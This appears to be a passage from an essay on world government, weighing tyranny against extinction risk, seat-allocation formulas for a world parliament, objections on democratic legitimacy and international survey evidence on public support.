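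| Limited jurisdiction | The government stretches its listed powers in an emergency | Courts, or member states strong enough to refuse |
| Forces in several hands | Commanders join the same plot, or the centre takes over their units one at a time | Whichever forces remain independent |

Courts and limits on jurisdiction help prevent tyranny only if people with enough power uphold them. The most important safeguard is therefore to divide control of the armed forces, so that someone can resist if a world government ignores those limits.

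Clark and Sohn's plan offers weak protection against tyranny because nobody could resist the World Peace Force. The 5 per cent limit on soldiers from any one country would make it harder for one nation to capture the force, but it would not help much if the commanders seized power for themselves. Bummel's plan and Deudney's arrangement offer more protection, but states that can resist a world government can also fight each other.

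A possible compromise is to let member states keep ordinary defensive forces while nobody keeps nuclear weapons. A war between members would still be terrible but less likely to end civilisation. The compromise would fail if some members hid warheads. It would also offer little protection against tyranny if the world government controlled the software that ran every member's weapons.

The chance of recovering from a tyranny can matter even more than the chance of falling into one. Suppose a world government had a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming a tyranny each year. If nobody could ever remove the tyranny, the chance of permanent tyranny within a thousand years would be about 63 per cent. If people instead had a 1 in 100 chance of ending it each year, a tyranny would last a century on average. The world would still spend about 9 per cent of its time under tyranny in the long run, but it would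 recover each time.

### Rivalry can also end in domination

Keeping states independent does not rule out a world tyranny. Kahler argued that without a planned federation, the strongest country or group of countries would eventually build an empire. In one path that 80,000 Hours describes, a government wins a decisive lead in AI and stops anyone else from catching up. Such a government would hold power because it had won, and it might have no constitution to restrain it.

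This weakens the case for using Caplan's 0.1 per cent as the risk of keeping the present system. That figure applies only if the number of countries does not fall, which nobody can guarantee. His overall estimate of 5 per cent may be a fairer starting point, although it includes some chance of peaceful unification.

A federation could reduce the risk of tyranny by ending the race for military dominance, but it would also create a central authority that a tyrant could capture. It is hard to say which effect would be larger. Kahler's choice between a planned world government and an unplanned empire is too narrow, because many states might stay independent for centuries. Nuclear weapons make conquest very dangerous, and rivals can often copy or steal a new technology before its owner gains complete control.

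### When would unification be worth the risk?

A simple calculation shows how the two dangers compare. The figures are illustrative. Suppose the risk of extinction this century is one in six, or 16.7 per cent, and unification would halve it. The gain is about 8.3 percentage points. (Ord's one in six already includes some risk of permanent tyranny, but the example treats it all as extinction to keep the two dangers separate.)

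If unification adds *t* percentage points to the chance of permanent tyranny, and that tyranny would be *w* times as bad as extinction, then unification is worth the risk only if *w* × *t* is less than 8.3.

| How bad permanent tyranny is compared with extinction (*w*) | Largest added chance of tyranny worth accepting (*t*) |
|---|---|
| One-tenth as bad | 83 points |
| Half as bad | 17 points |
| Equally bad | 8.3 points |
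| Twice as bad | 4.2 points |
| Ten times as bad | 0.8 points |

If unification added 5 percentage points to the chance of permanent tyranny, it would be worthwhile for someone who thought tyranny and extinction equally bad, but not for someone who thought tyranny twice as bad as extinction.

People have reasons for choosing very different weights. Ord, quoted by 80,000 Hours, counts a dystopia as an existential catastrophe if it destroys almost all of humanity's potential. A cruel regime that ended after a thousand years and left people free to recover would be "a dark age", so its weight might be far below 1. A regime that lasted until humanity died out could have a weight of 1 or more, since billions of people might suffer under it first. As a total utilitarian, Tännsjö would presumably give a low weight to a despotism whose subjects were fairly happy.

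The weight given to permanent tyranny relative to extinction can also decide which kind of world government is better. Suppose a limited federation would cut the risk of extinction by 3 percentage points and raise the risk of permanent tyranny by 1, while a surveillance state would cut the first risk by 12 points and raise the second by 10. If tyranny is as bad as extinction, both have a net benefit of 2 points. If tyranny is half as bad, the surveillance state has the larger net benefit, at 7 points compared with 2.5. If tyranny is twice as bad, the federation has a net benefit of 1 point and the surveillance state a net harm of 8.

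Caplan's estimates cover a thousand years, so the comparison should cover the same period. In the earlier example, unification after two centuries halved the risk from then on, which lowered the chance of catastrophe over a thousand years from 84 to 65 per cent, or about 19 points. If unification also raised the chance of lasting tyranny from Caplan's 5 per cent to his 25 per cent, a rise of 20 points, it would be slightly harmful even if tyranny were no worse than extinction. The result is close and combines two people's guesses, and a federation less prone to tyranny or a larger cut in risk would easily reverse it.

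Caplan would expect a much smaller gain, because he does not accept that the other dangers are so large. In his 2008 Econlib post, he wrote that nuclear war was the only threat in the book that gave him pause. If the risk of extinction were only 1 in 100 per century, halving it would reduce it by half a percentage point, and a small added chance of permanent tyranny would outweigh that gain.

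## Who would be represented, and would their decisions be legitimate?

Elections are one of the main safeguards against a world tyranny, but they work only if the losers accept the result. Countries differ so much in size, wealth and freedom that any way of dividing seats in a world assembly would give some of them a reason to reject the result.

### Four ways to share the seats

The General Assembly's rule is one state, one vote. The obvious democratic alternative is one person, one vote, with seats in proportion to population. Two other rules are compromises. Under the square-root rule, which the British scientist Lionel Penrose proposed in 1946, a country with four times the population gets twice the weight. Joseph Schwartzberg, one of the designers behind *A World Parliamentary Assembly*, averages three percentages. World Federalist Movement – Canada (2017) gives the formula:

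W = (P + C + M) / 3

W is a country's share of the votes, P is its share of the world's population, and C is its share of members' payments to the UN's regular budget over the past five years. M is its share of UN membership, which is 1 in 193, or 0.52 per cent, for every country.

India has about 1.46 billion people and Tuvalu about 10,000, so India's population is about 146,000 times as large. Under the square-root rule, India would have about 382 times Tuvalu's weight, the square root of that ratio, but each Tuvaluan would still count for about 382 times as much as each Indian. Schwartzberg's formula averages a country's shares of the world's population, the UN budget and the UN membership. India's shares are 17.8, 1.1 and 0.5 per cent, so its weight would be 6.5 per cent.

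The table uses 2025 populations. For Schwartzberg's formula, it also uses the budget shares the UN set for 2025 to 2027 rather than the amounts members paid.

| | One state, one vote | One person, one vote | Square-root rule | Schwartzberg's formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 0.5% | 17.8% | 4.6% | 6.5% |
| China | 0.5% | 17.3% | 4.5% | 12.6% |
| United States | 0.5% | 4.2% | 2.3% | 8.9% |
| Brazil | 0.5% | 2.6% | 1.8% | 1.5% |
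| Tuvalu | 0.5% | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 0.2% |
| All nine nuclear-armed states | 5% | 46% | 18% | 35% |

Giving each state one vote represents people unequally. The 128 least populous states have about 8 per cent of the world's people, according to the UNPA Campaign, which advocates a UN parliamentary assembly. With one more small state, they could form a two-thirds majority in the General Assembly.

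Allocating seats by one person, one vote would leave small states with little influence. India and China would have 35 per cent of the seats between them, and the assembly would need about 820,000 members for Tuvalu to have one seat. The campaign therefore recommends degressive proportionality, a rule that gives more populous countries more seats in total but fewer per person. In the models it cites, China would have between 3 and 10 per cent of the seats.

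The square-root rule is one version of this, and it gives up some of both kinds of equality. Indians and Chinese together would have 9 per cent of the voting weight, about a quarter of their share of the world's population. Tuvalu would be entitled to only a tenth of a seat in an assembly of 800, so designers usually add a minimum of one seat per country. With that minimum and 2017 populations, *A World Parliamentary Assembly* calculates that 53 countries with 0.5 per cent of the world's population would hold 6.7 per cent of the seats.

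Schwartzberg's formula treats rich and poor people unequally, since an American would count for almost six times as much as an Indian. Its results also change as countries grow richer or poorer. Schwartzberg (2004) calculated weights of 7.7 per cent for China and 7.3 per cent for Japan, but the same method now gives China 12.6 per cent and Japan about 3 per cent.

Because the formula counts money actually paid, a country that withheld its dues would gradually lose votes. If the United States paid nothing for five years, its share would fall from 8.9 per cent to about 1.6 per cent. Lopez-Claros and colleagues would remove this penalty by using the size of each country's economy instead of its contributions.

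Penrose used square roots to give citizens of large and small countries equal influence over world decisions. If voters are equally likely to choose either side, one person's chance of casting the deciding vote in a national election is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of voters. In a country with 100 times as many voters, each person has a tenth of the chance, so giving that country ten times the weight makes up the difference.

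But this reasoning depends on each country's delegates voting the same way. Advocates of a parliamentary assembly hope that delegates will vote with their political allies from other countries instead. If they did, Penrose's reason for favouring small countries would no longer apply, and seats in proportion to population would be fairer. The remaining reasons to over-represent small states would be to protect them as communities or to persuade them to join.

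The choice of rule also affects whether an assembly could reduce existential risk. Under the square-root rule, the nine nuclear-armed states would have 18 per cent of the weight, so the other countries could easily outvote them on disarmament but would struggle to make them comply. Schwartzberg's formula would give them 35 per cent. This share is harder to defend as democratic, but it would make the assembly less likely to pass decisions that the most powerful states ignored.

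### Members from undemocratic states

An assembly could admit delegates from countries without free and fair elections, or it could restrict membership to countries that elect their delegates freely.

The UNPA Campaign favours universal membership. An undemocratic country could take part if its parliament chose the delegates and included opposition groups in the delegation, but its government could not appoint delegates directly. This rule would be easy to satisfy on paper. China's National People's Congress includes eight small parties besides the Communist Party, and all of them accept Communist leadership.

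Jeffrey Laurenti, a UN policy analyst, considered undemocratic members an insurmountable obstacle because they would destroy the democratic character meant to justify the assembly. *A World Parliamentary Assembly* replies that authoritarian states did not prevent the creation of the UN, and that the General Assembly has endorsed democratic government even with such states as members. But a parliamentary assembly, unlike the General Assembly, would claim to represent people rather than governments, and delegates whom voters could not remove would make that claim less believable.

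The campaign also says that, under various seat formulas, most delegates would come from democracies. This no longer seems true unless one defines democracy generously. V-Dem, a research institute at the University of Gothenburg, counted 88 democracies and 91 autocracies in 2024, and estimated that 72 per cent of the world's people lived in the autocracies. On its classification, democracies would have roughly 28 per cent of the seats under one person, one vote and 40 per cent under the square-root rule. They would have close to half under one state, one vote or Schwartzberg's formula.

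These figures depend heavily on how India is classified. V-Dem classifies it as an electoral autocracy, a country whose elections are not sufficiently free and fair, while The Economist rates it as a flawed democracy in its index. Counting India as a democracy would probably produce a narrow democratic majority under Schwartzberg's formula, but not under one person, one vote or the square-root rule.

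*A World Parliamentary Assembly* is more optimistic partly because it uses a looser standard. It cites The Economist's index for 2018, which put 75 of 167 countries in its two democratic categories and 39 in a "hybrid" category between democracy and authoritarian rule. The chapter reaches its figure of 68 per cent "nonauthoritarian" countries only by including the hybrids.

Delegates from democracies would not necessarily control the assembly even if they held a majority of seats, because delegates from a one-party state would probably vote together. Suppose China had 36 of 800 seats. If the other members split 395 to 369 in favour of a proposal, China's delegates could defeat it by 405 to 395 by all voting against it.

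The campaign suggests protecting delegates with secret ballots, seating by political group, and rules against recalling members or tracking their votes. These measures might help a brave delegate from an autocracy, but secret ballots would also prevent voters in democracies from knowing how their representatives voted.

*A World Parliamentary Assembly* mentions another possible way to screen delegates, a list of minimum qualifications. It notes that excluding politicians who face legal cases over financial misconduct would disqualify 40 per cent of Brazil's legislature. In an authoritarian country, such a rule could do more harm than good, because the government could keep an opponent out of the assembly by bringing false charges.

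The alternative is to admit only democracies. Mathias Koenig-Archibugi, a political scientist at the London School of Economics, defends a version of this for a world state in *The Universal Republic* (2024). Membership would be open to every population that wanted to join and chose its representatives through free and fair elections. The world state could begin with some countries and expand.

A club like this would have a better claim to speak for its members' citizens, but it would exclude China, Russia and, by V-Dem's classification, India. It could not inspect a Chinese laboratory or limit a Chinese AI developer. Koenig-Archibugi also says that the world state must be strong enough to protect its citizens from outsiders. Until China joined, the same kind of arms race might therefore continue among fewer rivals.

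Universal membership seems better for an advisory assembly, since members could at least question each other and undemocratic governments could not use the assembly to command anyone. Whether to admit autocracies is a much harder choice for a federal government with an army. Admitting them would give dictators some control over the army, but excluding them would leave out some of the states whose weapons the federation was meant to control.

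### Who should have a say?

Supporters of global democracy often appeal to the principle of affected interests, which holds that people should have a say in decisions that affect them. If an AI company in California or a laboratory in Wuhan could cause a global catastrophe, people elsewhere have a reason to want a vote on its safety rules.

Oxford University Press' *Global Democracy* (2019), a case study for students of political theory, objects that being affected by decisions is not enough to justify an equal vote. Equal votes are fair only if people have roughly equal stakes in the decisions as a whole. People within a country usually do, because its government deals with nearly all of their basic interests, but people across the world often don't. International trade might account for 10 to 15 per cent of one country's economy and 60 to 70 per cent of another's, so equal votes on trade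 rules would give too much power to people with little at stake.

This objection is less convincing for existential risks, because everyone has a lot to lose from human extinction. But the costs of preventing it can be very unequal. Strict limits on AI would cost the United States and China far more than countries without large AI companies, and a rapid end to coal would hurt mining regions most. Even citizens with equal stakes in avoiding a catastrophe could vote to make others pay for preventing it.

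Climate change shows how hard it would be to give people votes in proportion to their stakes. Rising seas could make Tuvalu uninhabitable, so its people have a strong claim to more than the 0.0001 per cent of the vote that their population would give them. Yet Bangladesh has far more people who live near sea level. Any formula based on stakes would have to weigh the loss of a whole country against the loss of many more homes elsewhere, and voters would disagree about how to do that.

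If citizens vote on who may vote, somebody must already have chosen the voters for that decision. Theuns (2021), in *Pluralist Democracy and Non-Ideal Democratic Legitimacy*, rejects two common solutions: a different electorate for each issue and a single electorate for the whole world. Existing countries have the same problem, since wars or colonial officials often set their borders, so it is not a special reason to reject a world assembly. But national governments have a practical advantage because most of their citizens already accept them as the right body to hold elections.

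### Dahl's doubts

The political scientist Robert Dahl spent much of his career studying what makes a government democratic. In *On Democracy* (1998), he considered the hope that national governments might one day resemble local governments under a democratic international authority, much as city-states became part of larger countries. He regretfully rejected this hope as too optimistic.

Dahl's argument starts from the fact that citizens have little control over foreign policy even in long-established democracies. He thought it would be far harder for them to control an international organisation. To match a democratic country, it would need:

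- ways for citizens to take part in its decisions and influence them;
- citizens who knew about as much about its policies as they know about national ones;
- public competition among parties and candidates;
- elected representatives who could control its officials.

Dahl thought it very unlikely that any international body would meet all these requirements. He expected ministers, diplomats, officials and business leaders to make the real decisions by bargaining among themselves. The European Union already had elections and a parliament, but he thought they did little except ratify bargains that others had made.

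Dahl also saw that no seat formula could both give every citizen an equal vote and stop large countries from regularly outvoting small ones. A compromise might work, as it has in the United States, but could cause resentment if people lacked a strong common identity.

Dahl's concern about influence is easy to understand given the size of the world's population. In an assembly of 800, each member would represent about 10 million people on average, compared with about 2.7 million for a member of India's lower house and about 800,000 for a member of the US House of Representatives.

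However, a say in a small government is worth little if that government cannot solve the problem. Tuvaluans have great influence over their own government, but it can do almost nothing about sea levels. Dahl and Edward Tufte argued in 1973 that a reasonable democrat might give up some personal influence for a government better able to act. In *Is global democracy possible?*, Koenig-Archibugi (2011) uses this argument against Dahl's later scepticism. The argument works best for problems that national governments cannot solve alone, such as climate change and arms races.

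The European Parliament has also gained power since Dahl wrote. In 2009 the Treaty of Lisbon gave it a joint role with governments in about 45 more areas of policy. Koenig-Archibugi cites research suggesting that governments strengthened the parliament largely because they worried that moving decisions to the European level had weakened democracy. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes an advisory assembly might grow into a real parliament.

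But Dahl also doubted that the public would participate much, and the evidence on this is less encouraging. Only about half of eligible voters voted in the 2024 European election, 45 years after direct elections began. According to Oxford University Press, Europe has no mass political parties or trade unions organised across the continent. Conditions for shared public debate are much better in Europe than in the world as a whole, so a world parliament might gain formal powers long before most voters paid attention to it.

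Dahl accepted that international organisations might do valuable work, but wanted people to admit that their decisions would not be democratic. His position suggests a serious alternative to both proposals. Governments could create an agency to inspect dangerous laboratories and judge it by its results, without claiming that it represented humanity.

### The missing demos

Many critics believe that global democracy is impossible because the world's people do not form a demos, or single political community. The World Government Research Network's *New Thinking on an Old Dream* quotes the legal scholar Anne-Marie Slaughter, who says that human diversity makes a global demos "almost impossible to conceive". Niebuhr had similarly argued that a constitution could not create a community.

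In *No Global Demos, No Global Democracy?*, the political theorist Laura Valentini shows that critics of global democracy use "demos" in several senses. She examines four and concludes that none gives a reason to abandon global democracy as an ideal. Her conclusion leaves open whether a world government would work, because an ideal can be worth pursuing even if nobody can achieve it soon.

Koenig-Archibugi approaches the question by looking at countries. If every democracy had needed some condition that the world lacked, that would be good evidence against a world democracy. He tests five conditions that sceptics have suggested:

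| Supposed precondition | What the evidence showed |
|---|---|
| A state | Democracy needs some central authority, but not a complete monopoly of force, which the early United States lacked |
| A common culture | Across 166 countries, ethnic, linguistic and religious diversity had no significant effect on democracy |
| Wealth | Countries became democratic at almost every income level, though richer democracies were more likely to last |
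| Economic equality | Brazil and South Africa were democracies with inequality almost as high as the world's |
| Small size | Among more than 200 countries from 1960 to 2000, larger ones did better on several measures of democracy |

Some central authority was the only requirement that the test supported. The world does not yet have enough of it, but Koenig-Archibugi argues that countries can create more by agreement, as the members of the European Union did.

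India is his main example of a democracy that lacked several of these conditions at once. Its 1991 census recorded 114 languages, and Hindi was the main language of only about 40 per cent of the population. In 2004 nearly 40 per cent of adults could not read. Yet almost 60 per cent of its over 700 million eligible voters voted in the 2009 election.

India shows that a very large, poor and diverse country can hold competitive elections for decades, although its example is less reassuring now that V-Dem no longer classifies it as a democracy. But India already had a central government before its first general election in 1951–52, whereas a world federation would have to create its government and hold its first elections at about the same time.

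Another problem with using existing countries as evidence is that peoples who could not live under one government have often separated. The Soviet Union and Yugoslavia broke up along national lines after beginning to hold competitive elections. A study that looks mainly at surviving countries may therefore underestimate the harm diversity can do. The results show that diversity does not make democracy impossible, but they are weaker evidence that rival nations could form a democracy together.

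Koenig-Archibugi later attempted a more direct test using lasso, a statistical method that keeps the variables that best predict an outcome and drops the others. He applied it to data on how long democracies had lasted in most of the world's countries over 120 years, then entered figures for the whole world as if it were one country. The model predicted that a democratic world state would be about as likely to survive as the average country that had been democratic at some time since 1900, according to Democracy Without Borders' *A democratic global polity is more feasible and desirable than many think*.

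This is useful evidence against the claim that a world democracy would certainly collapse. But no country in the data had 8 billion people or lacked foreign neighbours, so the model had to extrapolate well beyond the data. The prediction is also not especially comforting, because many national democracies have collapsed since 1900.

### Minorities that always lose

Most people accept losing a vote if they might win the next one. According to an Oxford University Press publication, a world assembly could easily produce permanent minorities, groups that lose on nearly every issue they care about. The world's regions face different problems and have different interests, and some have little contact with one another. People in a region that always lost would have good reason to think strangers were ruling them.

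Under one person, one vote, Asian delegates could outvote everyone else, since Asia has about 59 per cent of the world's people and Europe only 9 per cent. However, India, China, Japan, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia rarely agree on anything important. James Madison, who helped draft the US Constitution, argued that a larger republic can make permanent majorities less likely because it contains more groups with different interests. Minorities might also find allies abroad. Indigenous peoples, for instance, are outnumbered in most of their countries but could form a group of delegates from many parts of the world.

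The most likely permanent minorities in a federation concerned with existential risk would be the countries that have the dangerous technologies. Most states have no nuclear weapons or advanced AI companies, so their delegates could vote for strict controls that would barely affect their own countries. Unlike the minorities that supporters of democracy usually worry about, these would include some of the most powerful states in the world. If they were repeatedly outvoted, they might leave the federation, perhaps taking their weapons with them.

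Countries sometimes protect minorities by requiring broad agreement among their main groups, or by leaving many decisions to regional governments. A federal world government could do both. But requiring the nuclear-armed states to agree to disarmament would restore something like the Security Council veto. Requiring a large majority would protect minorities less strongly. If decisions needed a two-thirds majority, the nine nuclear-armed states together could block them under one person, one vote or Schwartzberg's formula, but would need allies under the square-root rule.

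### What voters would know

Somin believes that a world government would worsen voter ignorance, a problem every democracy already has. He calls this ignorance rational because one vote hardly ever matters, so most people have little reason to study politics. In an essay for the Cato Institute, he notes that many Americans cannot name the three branches of their federal government, and asks how well they would understand the problems of Africans or Chinese, and vice versa.

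Voters in a national election can rely on familiar parties, newspapers and interest groups to tell them what is happening. According to a work published by Oxford University Press, the global equivalents are much too weak. Large campaign groups exist, but they represent mostly Western concerns and struggle even to monitor basic human rights abuses. Unless voters had better sources of information, officials and well-funded lobbies could do much as they liked.

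How serious this problem is depends on what the world government does. Voters would find it very hard to follow one that set taxes, migration rules and industrial policy for 193 countries. A federation with three or four responsibilities would be easier to follow than most national governments. Voters could ask whether its inspectors had found an illegal laboratory without understanding Chinese or American domestic politics.

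The few subjects that federalists want a world government to control are technical and often secret. Few people can judge whether an AI system is safe or how many centrifuges a country needs for its power stations. Voters already face this difficulty with national governments, which make these decisions anyway. A world government would therefore be harder for voters to judge mainly because it would be more distant, its politicians would be less familiar, and voters could not compare its record with another government's.

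Indirect elections would reduce how much voters needed to know. If national parliaments chose the members, as most plans for a UN parliamentary assembly propose for the initial stage, people who follow politics for a living would make the choice. But this would worsen the problem Dahl complained about, because ordinary citizens would have even less influence.

### Why anyone should heed an advisory assembly

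Many of these objections are much weaker if the assembly can only advise. A permanent minority suffers less if the majority cannot command it, and unequal stakes matter less if nobody has to obey the vote. Voters also do less damage by electing a poor adviser than by electing a poor ruler. Dahl's standards are for bodies that govern, so an assembly that only held hearings and made recommendations could be useful without meeting them.

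Governments would probably still argue about seats from the beginning, because advocates hope the assembly will eventually make law, and it is difficult to take seats away from countries that already have them. A populous country that accepted a small share of seats because the votes were only advisory might later have the same small share of a legislature.

An advisory assembly would also depend more on its reputation than a legislature does, because people may obey a law they consider unfair to avoid punishment by a court but can ignore advice they consider unfair. Suppose an assembly of 800 voted by 420 to 380 for a pause in the most dangerous AI research. The American government could reply that the United States had only 18 seats, that half the members came from autocracies, and that most of the countries whose members made up the majority had no AI industry to lose. Those objections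 might all be true even if the recommendation were sensible.

The assembly could also earn attention by producing good evidence. A committee that found a serious error in a government's safety claims would deserve a hearing whatever formula was used to choose its members, just as a good scientific panel does without being elected. But if good evidence were the assembly's only source of authority, a panel of experts could do the same job for less money.

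Elected members could provide evidence that experts cannot, by showing that a proposal has support across political divisions. Washington would find it difficult to dismiss a recommendation as foreign interference if delegates from both American parties backed it, along with members from India, Brazil and Europe. Support from Chinese delegates would be harder to interpret because they might only be following Beijing's instructions, though even those instructions would be useful to know before a negotiation. For an advisory body, who voted for a proposal may therefore matter more than whether it won a majority, and secret ballots would hide who voted for it.

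## What the public says it wants

In one large international survey, about seven in ten people favoured a democratic world government, but in another only four in ten favoured a world parliament. Supporters and opponents of world government have both tended to assume that most people are against it. James Yunker, who favours the idea, wrote in 2011 that it "is currently rejected by a large majority of the world's population", but gave no data.

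### Different descriptions of a world government

Ghassim and Pauli (2024), in *Who on Earth Wants a World Government, What Kind, and Why?*, surveyed more than 42,000 people in 17 countries between 2017 and 2021. These countries have 54 per cent of the world's population and include all five permanent members of the UN Security Council. Each person read a randomly assigned description of a world government, so differences between the groups' answers should come from the wording.

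One group gave its opinion on "the establishment of a world government" without further details. Another read that the government would be democratic, with people represented through "free and fair elections or other ways of citizen participation". A third read that it would have "the right and the power" to tackle global issues such as climate change, poverty and peace, and that national governments would keep control of everything else. A fourth read both descriptions. In 2021 Ghassim and Pauli added versions that used the coronavirus pandemic as the example.

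People answered on a six-point scale from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support", with no neutral option. The table counts the three favourable answers as support.

| Description | Support, countries weighted equally | Support, weighted by population |
|---|---|---|
| No details | 48% | 58% |
| Democratic | 67% | 71% |
| Focused on global issues | 66% | 69% |
| Democratic and focused on global issues | 69% | 72% |
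| Focused on the pandemic (ten countries, 2021) | 64% | 69% |
| Democratic and focused on the pandemic (ten countries, 2021) | 72% | 74% |

With countries weighted equally, the word "democratic" and its explanation added 19 points to support, and the focus on global issues added 18. Together they added only 21, so they seem to reassure many of the same people. Perhaps those people imagine a world government as a dictatorship, or as a government that runs everything, and either description makes the idea less alarming. Strong opposition was 19 per cent among people who read no details and 9 per cent among those who read both descriptions.

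When respondents read no details about a world government, majorities in 11 of the 17 countries opposed it. When they read both descriptions, majorities supported it in every country except the United States. Americans rejected every version, and 45 per cent supported this one. Support elsewhere ranged from 56 per cent in Russia and 58 per cent in Argentina to 82 per cent in Egypt.

These percentages leave out people who gave no opinion, who were few in most countries but made up 31 per cent of the American sample and 22 per cent of the British one. If such people were equally common in every group, only about 31 per cent of all the Americans who read both descriptions said they were in favour, and about 50 per cent of the British.

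### A world parliament in 101 countries

In September 2025 the survey company Nira Data asked over 117,000 people in 101 countries whether they were for or against "the creation of a citizen-elected World Parliament to handle global issues". Democracy Without Borders, which campaigns for such a parliament, commissioned the survey and reported the results in *Global Public Opinion on a World Parliament* (2026). Weighted by population, 40 per cent were in favour, 27 per cent were against and 33 per cent chose the neutral answer.

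Supporters outnumbered opponents in 85 countries, but they were an absolute majority in only five: Mozambique, Turkey, Senegal, Côte d'Ivoire and Cameroon. With each country weighted equally, Sub-Saharan Africa was the most favourable region and Europe the least.

| Region | For | Neutral | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 48% | 27% | 25% |
| Middle East and North Africa | 39% | 37% | 24% |
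| Asia and the Pacific | 37% | 35% | 28% |
| Americas | 36% | 38% | 26% |
| Europe | 35% | 36% | 29% |

The gap between free and less free countries was larger than most of these regional gaps. Opponents outnumbered supporters in 16 countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights and civil liberties, classes all 16 as free. On average, supporters led by 4 points in free countries, 16 in partly free countries and 17 in countries rated not free. Ghassim and Pauli found a similar pattern, with 64 per cent support for the fully described government in free countries and 74 per cent in the rest.

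Democracy Without Borders suggests that people in authoritarian countries may hope a world parliament would help make their own countries democratic, while people in free countries may fear that authoritarian states would influence it. That fear would be reasonable, since by V-Dem's count most of the world's people live in autocracies. But Nira Data did not ask people for their reasons, and some people in authoritarian countries may not answer political questions candidly.

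The organisation also thinks that people far from power are more likely to support the idea. This fits the results for income, because 48 per cent of people with above-average incomes were opposed but only 20 per cent of those with below-average incomes. The results for employment are different, because supporters led by 27 points among full-time employees but by only 2 points among people looking for work.

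### Why the results differ

Nira Data's survey covered all 17 countries in Ghassim and Pauli's study, so the results can be compared directly. The next table shows support for a democratic world government focused on global issues beside the answers on a world parliament. Some figures are sums of rounded percentages and may be off by one percentage point.

| Country | For a world government (Ghassim and Pauli) | For a world parliament (Nira Data) | Neutral | Against |
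|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 82% | 43% | 40% | 17% |
| India | 80% | 47% | 22% | 31% |
| Indonesia | 80% | 31% | 52% | 17% |
| China | 71% | 37% | 36% | 28% |
| France | 67% | 29% | 39% | 32% |
| United Kingdom | 64% | 25% | 41% | 34% |
| Russia | 56% | 38% | 36% | 27% |
| United States | 45% | 27% | 38% | 35% |
| Average of all 17 | 69% | 36% | 37% | 26% |

The neutral option probably explains most of the gap between 36 and 69 per cent. Among respondents in these 17 countries who did not choose it, 58 per cent supported a world parliament. If the neutral respondents would have split the same way when pressed, the option accounts for about two-thirds of the gap. Indonesia is the clearest case, since more than half of its respondents were neutral.

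Ghassim and Pauli left out a neutral option because they thought a neutral answer would be hard to tell apart from no answer. But a forced choice can make a weak preference look firmer than it is. The fully described world government had 69 per cent support, but 28 points of that came from people who only "somewhat" supported it. Many of them might have chosen a neutral answer if they could.

Wording may explain much of the rest. Ghassim and Pauli's full description named three popular goals and said that national governments would keep control of other matters, while Nira Data's single sentence did neither. YouGov also used a long description in a third poll, which covered 15 countries and was for the Friedrich Ebert Foundation, a German political foundation. It described a world parliament with seats based on population that would deal with peace, climate change and pandemics and could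 sometimes pass binding laws. On average 60 per cent were in favour and 22 per cent against, according to Andreas Bummel's *Public Support for a World Parliament is Surprisingly Strong and Widespread* (Global Governance Forum, 2023). In Japan 63 per cent supported this version, compared with 29 per cent in Nira Data's survey, where 54 per cent were neutral.

Both surveys took place online, so they missed people without internet access, who are most numerous in poor countries. Ghassim and Pauli adjusted their results for age, gender, region and education, whereas Nira Data adjusted only for age and gender, and 56 per cent of its respondents were highly educated. Among highly educated people, 34 per cent were in favour, compared with 49 per cent of those with little education, so adjusting for education would probably have raised Nira Data's overall figure.

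Opinion may also have cooled between 2021 and 2025. Two surveys with different questions cannot show whether it did.

### Whether support would survive a campaign

Neither survey told people what their country would have to give up or asked them to consider paying a world tax, giving up an army or obeying a law that their own representatives had opposed. The phrase "the right and the power" implies some enforcement, but people had to infer that.

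The best evidence on whether people support global policies that would cost them money comes from climate policy. In *Majority support for global redistributive and climate policies*, Fabre, Douenne and Mattauch (2025) asked 8,000 people in the United States and four European countries about a plan for a worldwide limit on carbon emissions. Companies would buy permits to pollute, and the money would pay for an equal basic income for every adult in the world. After being told how much a typical person in their country would lose, 76 per cent of Europeans and 54 per cent of Americans still supported the plan. When people could sign a petition that their head of state's office would hear about, support fell to 69 per cent in Europe and hardly changed in the United States.

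Arguments made more difference. Support was 11 points lower among Americans who first read six points against the plan and three in its favour than among those who saw no list. Asking people to think of pros and cons lowered it by 7 points. In a separate survey of 20 countries, Fabre and colleagues compared support for a global carbon tax, with its cost to households stated, and a global carbon limit, with no cost stated. In high-income countries, support for the tax was about 28 points lower, although some people may have preferred the limit because they thought it would work better.

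If support for the world government in Ghassim and Pauli's full description fell by 11 points in every country, the average would drop from 69 to 58 per cent. Russia and Argentina would lose their majorities in favour, the United States already has none, and the United Kingdom would keep a narrow one, at 53 per cent. This estimate is rough, because the 11-point drop was measured in one country, for a different policy, after a few minutes' reading. A campaign about giving up national armies could reduce support far more.

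Much would depend on who led the opposition. In an experiment with almost 10,000 people in three countries, *Elite Communication and the Popular Legitimacy of International Organizations* (2020) found that messages from national governments and civil society groups influenced opinion more than those from international organisations. In a ten-country experiment, Ghassim found that criticism from governments and protesters had a limited effect on support for the UN, the World Bank and the World Health Organization, and that the organisations could generally neutralise it by replying. A new world parliament would have no record to cite in its reply.

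One study also offers some evidence on national control. Ghassim, Mathias Koenig-Archibugi and Luis Cabrera asked people in Argentina, China, India, Russia, Spain and the United States to choose between alternative versions of the UN. According to Good Authority's *Global citizens want a stronger and more democratic United Nations*, the study covered vetoes, the division of votes, how binding decisions should be and how the UN should enforce them. Their article, *Public Opinion on Institutional Designs for the United Nations* (2022), reports widespread support for increasing the UN's authority over its members, or at least maintaining it.

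However, people's preferences also varied with whether their own country would gain or lose influence. An Indian and an American who both say they want a world parliament may therefore have different parliaments in mind. Nira Data did not say how countries would share the seats, and some people who supported a parliament might change their minds once they saw the formula.

### How dissatisfied people are with the present system

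Support for a new institution is more likely to last if people think something is wrong with the existing ones. Ghassim's *Perceptions of a Global Democratic Deficit* reports surveys of 17 countries between 2018 and 2021, in which most people did not regard global governance as highly undemocratic. About 63 per cent considered international organisations such as the UN at least "rather democratic", and about half thought the same of world politics as a whole.

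The results give the campaign for a UN parliamentary assembly only partial support. In the ten countries surveyed in 2021, 73 per cent of people thought citizens like themselves had little influence over international organisations, which is the campaign's basic complaint. But 58 per cent also thought these organisations' policies were to their advantage. Many people seem willing to accept having little say as long as the results are good. Telling respondents about the Security Council veto, the World Bank's voting system and the World Health Organization's funding did not significantly change their views.

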